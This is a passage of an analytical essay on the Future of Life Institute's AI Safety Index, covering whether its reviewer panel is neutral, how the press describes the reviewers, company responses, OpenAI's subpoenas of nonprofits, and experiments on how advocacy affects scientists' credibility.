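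The transparency index has a slightly lower correlation with the Index's letter grades for Information Sharing (0.75) than with its overall scores, even though Information Sharing is the most similar part of the Index. That domain includes political positions and voluntary pledges, whereas Wan and colleagues ask about matters such as training data and energy use.

#### Agreement proves less than it seems

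The Index uses evidence from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, so a mistake by either could affect the Index in the same way. Agreement between the scorecards is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had been produced separately.

SaferAI's material doesn't account for all of its agreement with the Index, though. If FLI had left out Safety Frameworks and averaged the other five domains, the five companies that both it and SaferAI rate would have stayed in the same order, whatever the exact averages behind the published letters, and the correlation would still be 0.90. But five companies can be ordered in only 120 ways, and a second swapped pair would reduce the correlation to 0.80.

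All these graders depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes thorough documents will tend to look good to all of them, even when its practices are worse than the documents suggest. SaferAI's team, AI Lab Watch's single grader and FLI's volunteers could therefore agree perfectly and all make the same mistake.

### What a sponsor could publish

None of these outside checks isolates the effect of the reviewers, because the other scorecards also differ in their questions, weights or evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could isolate it with data it already has. FLI says it keeps individual grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment", but it could publish much more while still keeping them confidential.

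The number of graders in each domain would be the easiest addition. It would let readers choose the right column in the table of gaps without identifying any reviewer. Domain averages to two decimal places would also help, because they would distinguish a unanimous F from one just below a D-.

FLI could also recalculate the results with each reviewer left out in turn. If Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swapped places in three of seven recalculations and no other companies did, readers would know that only the order of fifth and sixth place depended on a single reviewer. This would also show whether leaving out one reviewer ever raised Anthropic's C+ to a B-.

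FLI should publish these results as a summary, because the full figures would reveal individual reviewers' grades. If a company's average from seven reviewers is 2.00 and rises to 2.05 when one is left out, that reviewer's grade must have been 7 × 2.00 − 6 × 2.05 = 1.7, a C-. Even without names, colleagues might guess who gave an unusual set of grades. Reporting only how many recalculations changed a company's place or overall letter would be safer.

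Leaving reviewers out can't reveal an opinion that all of them share, because the remaining reviewers still hold it. To detect one, the sponsor needs a second panel to grade the same sheets on the same scale without seeing the original panel's results. Any difference would then come from the reviewers. If the second panel graded every company about 0.4 points lower, it would be stricter. If it graded only Mistral higher, the two panels would probably disagree about something specific to Mistral, such as open weights.

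The choice of the second panel determines what the test measures. Seven more academics with similar views would show how much the grades depend on which academics happened to be available. To test how much the grades depend on profession and opinion, the panel would need to include auditors, lawyers and people less worried about AI. If this more varied panel still gave grades close to the original ones, critics of the original panel would have a weaker case.

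Someone outside FLI could run this test, because FLI publishes its grading sheets in full. The best time would be just before an edition comes out, since anyone grading the July 2026 sheets now may already know the results. The sheets run to about 85 pages, which is a lot to ask of volunteers, so a second panel could start with the 11 pages on Existential Safety.

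## Whether audiences regard the panel as neutral

A second panel could show how much the grades depend on the reviewers, but not whether other people regard those reviewers as neutral. A company may dismiss a fair panel because FLI chose it, while readers who never look up the members may accept a slanted one. People can also trust an expert they don't consider neutral, such as a doctor who campaigns against smoking.

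There seems to be no survey of what journalists, officials or the public think of the Index's reviewers, so the evidence is indirect.

### How reporters describe the panel

Eight news reports, at least one for each edition, give a rough idea of the coverage. TIME covered the first edition in December 2024. The Guardian's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) and Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) cover the July 2025 edition. Three reports cover the December 2025 edition, namely Kachwala's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) for Reuters, Davies's *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* for Euronews, and Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), which Fortune republished from Tech Brew. Axios and the news agency AFP covered the July 2026 edition, and La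 Nación in Paraguay ran the AFP story as *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026).

| Report | Edition | Description of the graders | What readers learned about FLI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Dec 2024 | "seven independent experts" | Its 2023 letter called for a pause on large-scale AI training |
| The Guardian | July 2025 | "a panel of AI experts" | It campaigns for safer use of new technology |
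| Semafor | July 2025 | None | Nothing beyond "respected" non-profit |
| Kachwala (Reuters) | Dec 2025 | "an independent panel of experts" | It has raised concerns about the risks of intelligent machines |
| Davies (Euronews) | Dec 2025 | "independent panel of experts" | It organised a petition on superintelligence |
| Kulp (Fortune) | Dec 2025 | "a panel of AI academics and governance experts" | It enlisted public figures to oppose work towards superintelligence |
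| La Nación (AFP) | July 2026 | None | Nothing beyond US think tank on AI safety |
| Axios | July 2026 | "seven outside reviewers" | It has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk |

Three of the eight articles called the panel independent, and six at least hinted at FLI's position. But only Axios connected that position to the reviewers' views and presented both as a reason for caution. The Guardian came closest to doing the same, by describing Sneha Revanur's organisation as a campaign group. Davies explained FLI's part in the petition for a ban near the end of a long article, well after the grades, leaving readers to infer that the petition's organiser had also chosen the graders. Kachwala attributed the same petition to "a group including" Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, without mentioning that FLI had organised it.

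Eight reports are a small sample. The Future of Life Institute also listed The Economist and Bloomberg among the outlets that covered the July 2025 edition, and they may have handled the question differently.

Reporters seem to take their description of the panel from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) press releases. In the July 2025 release, Hardin wrote of "leading experts" and an "expert review panel", and neither outlet in the sample called the panel independent. Five months later, Cumming wrote of "an independent panel of leading experts", and two of the three reports used almost the same phrase. Kachwala attributed it to FLI, while Davies used it in her own voice. In July 2026, however, FLI called the evaluation "impartial", and Axios used the word "outside" instead.

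"Outside" describes the reviewers better than "independent", because it means only that they don't work for FLI. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the US public radio programme Here & Now, used "third-party review", which is true in that the companies did not grade themselves. Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), a newsletter on the same edition, went further, calling Anthropic the world's safest AI company "according to independent experts who evaluate these things". A reader could take these experts for a standing professional body, when they were seven volunteers whom a campaigning organisation had picked.

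Some coverage did not make clear who the reviewers were. Davies wrote that "independent analysts who studied the report" had found no testable plan for controlling advanced AI, then quoted Stuart Russell. The article did not mention that Russell had graded the companies for that report, so he came across as an outsider confirming its findings.

Semafor and AFP didn't mention the panel and attributed the ratings to FLI. To their readers, the Index seemed as neutral as FLI did, and a better-balanced panel wouldn't have changed that.

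### How the graded companies respond

The graded companies have said little publicly about the reviewers. In December 2024, TIME got no comment from any of the six companies graded. In July 2025, Google DeepMind told The Guardian that FLI's report and a SaferAI report published the same day did not take into account "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". In December 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI sent Reuters and Euronews general statements about their commitment to safety. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response, and five other companies did not reply. In July 2026, Mistral objected to how the Index treats open models.

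None of these replies accuses a reviewer of bias. Only two raise an actual objection, and they object to the evidence and the method. The absence of accusations is a weak sign of approval, because a company gains little from a public quarrel with well-known scientists, and a general statement about safety ends press coverage sooner.

FLI prefers to cite participation in its survey. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios in July 2026 that more than half the companies had taken part, after "little-to-no interest" at first, and said, "It shows that they care." But the share of companies that answered fell from 63% (five of eight) in December 2025 to 56% (five of nine) in July 2026. According to Kulp, Meta was the only American company that didn't answer in December. By July, Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out.

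No counts were found for the first two editions, so Tegmark's longer comparison is hard to check. Cumming described the December 2025 responses as five companies taking part "for the first time". But the Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that xAI had failed to answer "for the first time since the first edition", which implies xAI had already answered in July 2025. Cumming may have meant that the total had reached five for the first time.

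A company can answer survey questions about its whistleblowing rules or outside testing without accepting the judges. It also has a selfish reason to answer, because doing so can raise its grade.

In July 2026, the five companies that answered all ranked above the four that didn't. If answering were unrelated to rank, this would happen once in 126 times. The direct credit for answering, about 0.07 points with equal weights, is too small to explain the result. More likely, the answers filled gaps that reviewers would otherwise have marked down, or companies with more to report were more willing to report it. Either could be true even if none of the companies thought the panel was neutral.

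A company citing a poor grade in its own safety report, or crediting the Index for a policy change, would be better evidence of acceptance. Tegmark told Kulp that companies had improved over time, giving Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example. He also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Both claims come from the sponsor, and a company could be responding to the survey questions rather than the grades.

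### OpenAI's demands to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI challenged the independence of several of its critics in court. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of the company. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* named among the recipients FLI, which sponsors the Index, and Encode, the organisation of a reviewer who has sat on every panel.

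OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal battle with Elon Musk and used many of them to ask whether the recipient had any connection to him or his money. Musk runs xAI, a rival that the Index also grades. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* notes that Encode had taken a limited part in the case by filing a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments.

OpenAI presented the subpoenas as an ordinary search for conflicts of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company's Jason Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and that OpenAI wanted to uncover possible ties to competitors. He added that OpenAI had not brought a separate lawsuit against Encode. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question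 of "who is really funding them".

The non-profits told NBC News that the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation. The Midas Project, another watchdog group, reported that OpenAI had also asked for the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, a request that went well beyond funding. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had trouble believing "that we are an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this".

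It is unclear whether FLI or Encode ever had to hand over anything. In August 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from seeking more documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any role Meta had in it, as Koenig reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). That ruling concerned a different set of demands.

It is fair to ask who funds a critic, and Musk did fund FLI's first grants, years before he founded xAI. But funding is only part of the argument about neutrality. Calvin claims sincerity in his reply, yet an organisation that campaigns for AI laws is not neutral, however sincere it is. Revanur would have been just as much an advocate when she graded OpenAI even if the company had proved that Encode never received money from a competitor.

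A company's participation in the survey is also weak evidence that it trusts FLI. OpenAI answered FLI's questions for the December 2025 edition within months of demanding information about FLI's links to Musk. It evidently thought answering was worthwhile even though it doubted FLI's independence.

### Experiments on experts who campaign

Climate researchers have tested whether experts lose credibility by taking sides. John Kotcher and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2017. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors, describes the design. In 2014 the team showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts varied in their degree of advocacy.

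*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (ScienceBlog, 2017) reports that advocacy harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of his colleagues in five of six cases. The exception was a post in favour of nuclear power. The article also quotes a commentary by the climate scientist Simon Donner, who welcomed the findings but warned that they were no "green light" for scientists to say anything they like.

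*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) followed up the exception by comparing a scientist who only gave information with one who backed an uncontroversial solution and one who backed a controversial one. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) concludes from that study and Kotcher's that advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility only when the policy is very specific or highly controversial.

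Van Sebille and colleagues ran a newer experiment in which 996 Dutch adults read one of two versions of a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version he gave the facts, and in the other he also urged readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers then used a seven-point scale to rate him on nine traits, such as honesty and expertise. The campaigning professor scored slightly higher (*p* = 0.005), mainly because readers found him more sensitive and caring. But readers who worried less about climate change tended to rate him lower when he campaigned. Van Sebille and colleagues would like to see the test repeated on a more controversial subject than gardens.

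Other experiments have found that scientists clearly lose credibility when they show political leanings. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of academics, with political leanings taken from real tweets. Participants found the politically neutral scientists the most credible.

| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
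|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The team got the same main results from another 2,000 Americans. It also tested 135 journalists, who matter to a scorecard because most people hear about the grades through them. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists 5% less, although the second difference could be due to chance. Both the public and the journalists gave lower ratings to scientists from the side they opposed.

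These results are compatible with Kotcher's. Dr. Wilson gave his opinion on climate policy, which is close to his subject, whereas the tweets in the later study linked a scientist to a political camp. An Index reviewer who signs a letter about superintelligence is more like Wilson than like the scientist who tweeted. That would be less true if readers came to see AI regulation as one party's cause. This hasn't happened so far with FLI's petition, whose signatories include both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

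#### What applies to a grading panel

None of these experiments tested a panel that grades companies. The closest finding comes from a 2021 study by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, which van Sebille and colleagues summarise. About 70% of Germans and 74% of Americans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. This result is less reassuring for a grader than for a professor who writes newspaper columns, because objectivity is the quality a grader needs most.

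A ban on superintelligence is more controversial with some audiences than with others. A majority of the likely US voters in FLI's poll wanted one, whereas most researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence opposed halting research on human-level AI. If Beall's result carries over, the reviewers' signatures may do little harm to their credibility with the public, but a good deal more with the researchers and companies the Index is meant to influence. The Dutch finding about unconcerned readers also supports this.

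*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the nearest study on AI risk, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the survey didn't ask whether they considered the speakers neutral. The results suggest that newcomers are easier to alarm than experts, but they don't show how newcomers would respond to a disclosure about the speakers.

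No experiment was found on disclosing the sponsor of an AI scorecard either. One would be fairly cheap to run. A researcher could give people the same short news report on the July 2026 grades, with different descriptions of the panel: "independent experts", "outside reviewers", or "outside reviewers" plus a sentence about FLI's campaigns. Readers would separately rate how neutral the panel is and how much they believe the grades. Each version would need about 500 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the Dutch experiment, which was about 0.18 standard deviations. Company staff and legislative aides would be harder to recruit than the public, but their opinion of the panel matters more.

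### Which disclosures help and which may hurt

Disclosing motives is probably the safest choice. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Anna Rabinovich and colleagues in which scientists lost trust when they used a persuasive tone instead of an informative one. The cause was a mismatch between what people expected of the scientist and what they got, and the loss disappeared when the scientist was open about the motive. A reader who expects a neutral test and later discovers FLI's campaigns has had exactly that kind of surprise. FLI could prevent it with a few plain sentences in the press release:

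FLI chose the seven outside reviewers who assigned the grades, and it has funded organisations that two of them lead. FLI also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and five of the reviewers support such a ban.

The sentence about funding should also help. O'Leary's question about who is really paying has much less force if the answer is printed beside the grades, because a company that raises it would be telling readers nothing new.

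The sentence about the ban is riskier. A general concern about AI is unlikely to put many people off, but support for a specific, disputed policy might, as Wilson's post on nuclear power did. FLI should still publish the sentence, since the signatures are already public and readers would otherwise trust the panel partly because they didn't know about them. Publishing each reviewer's conditions for a good grade alongside it would limit the damage.

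Alabrese and colleagues found that a partisan label lowers a researcher's credibility even when it has no bearing on the research, so a sponsor has no reason to ask reviewers how they vote.
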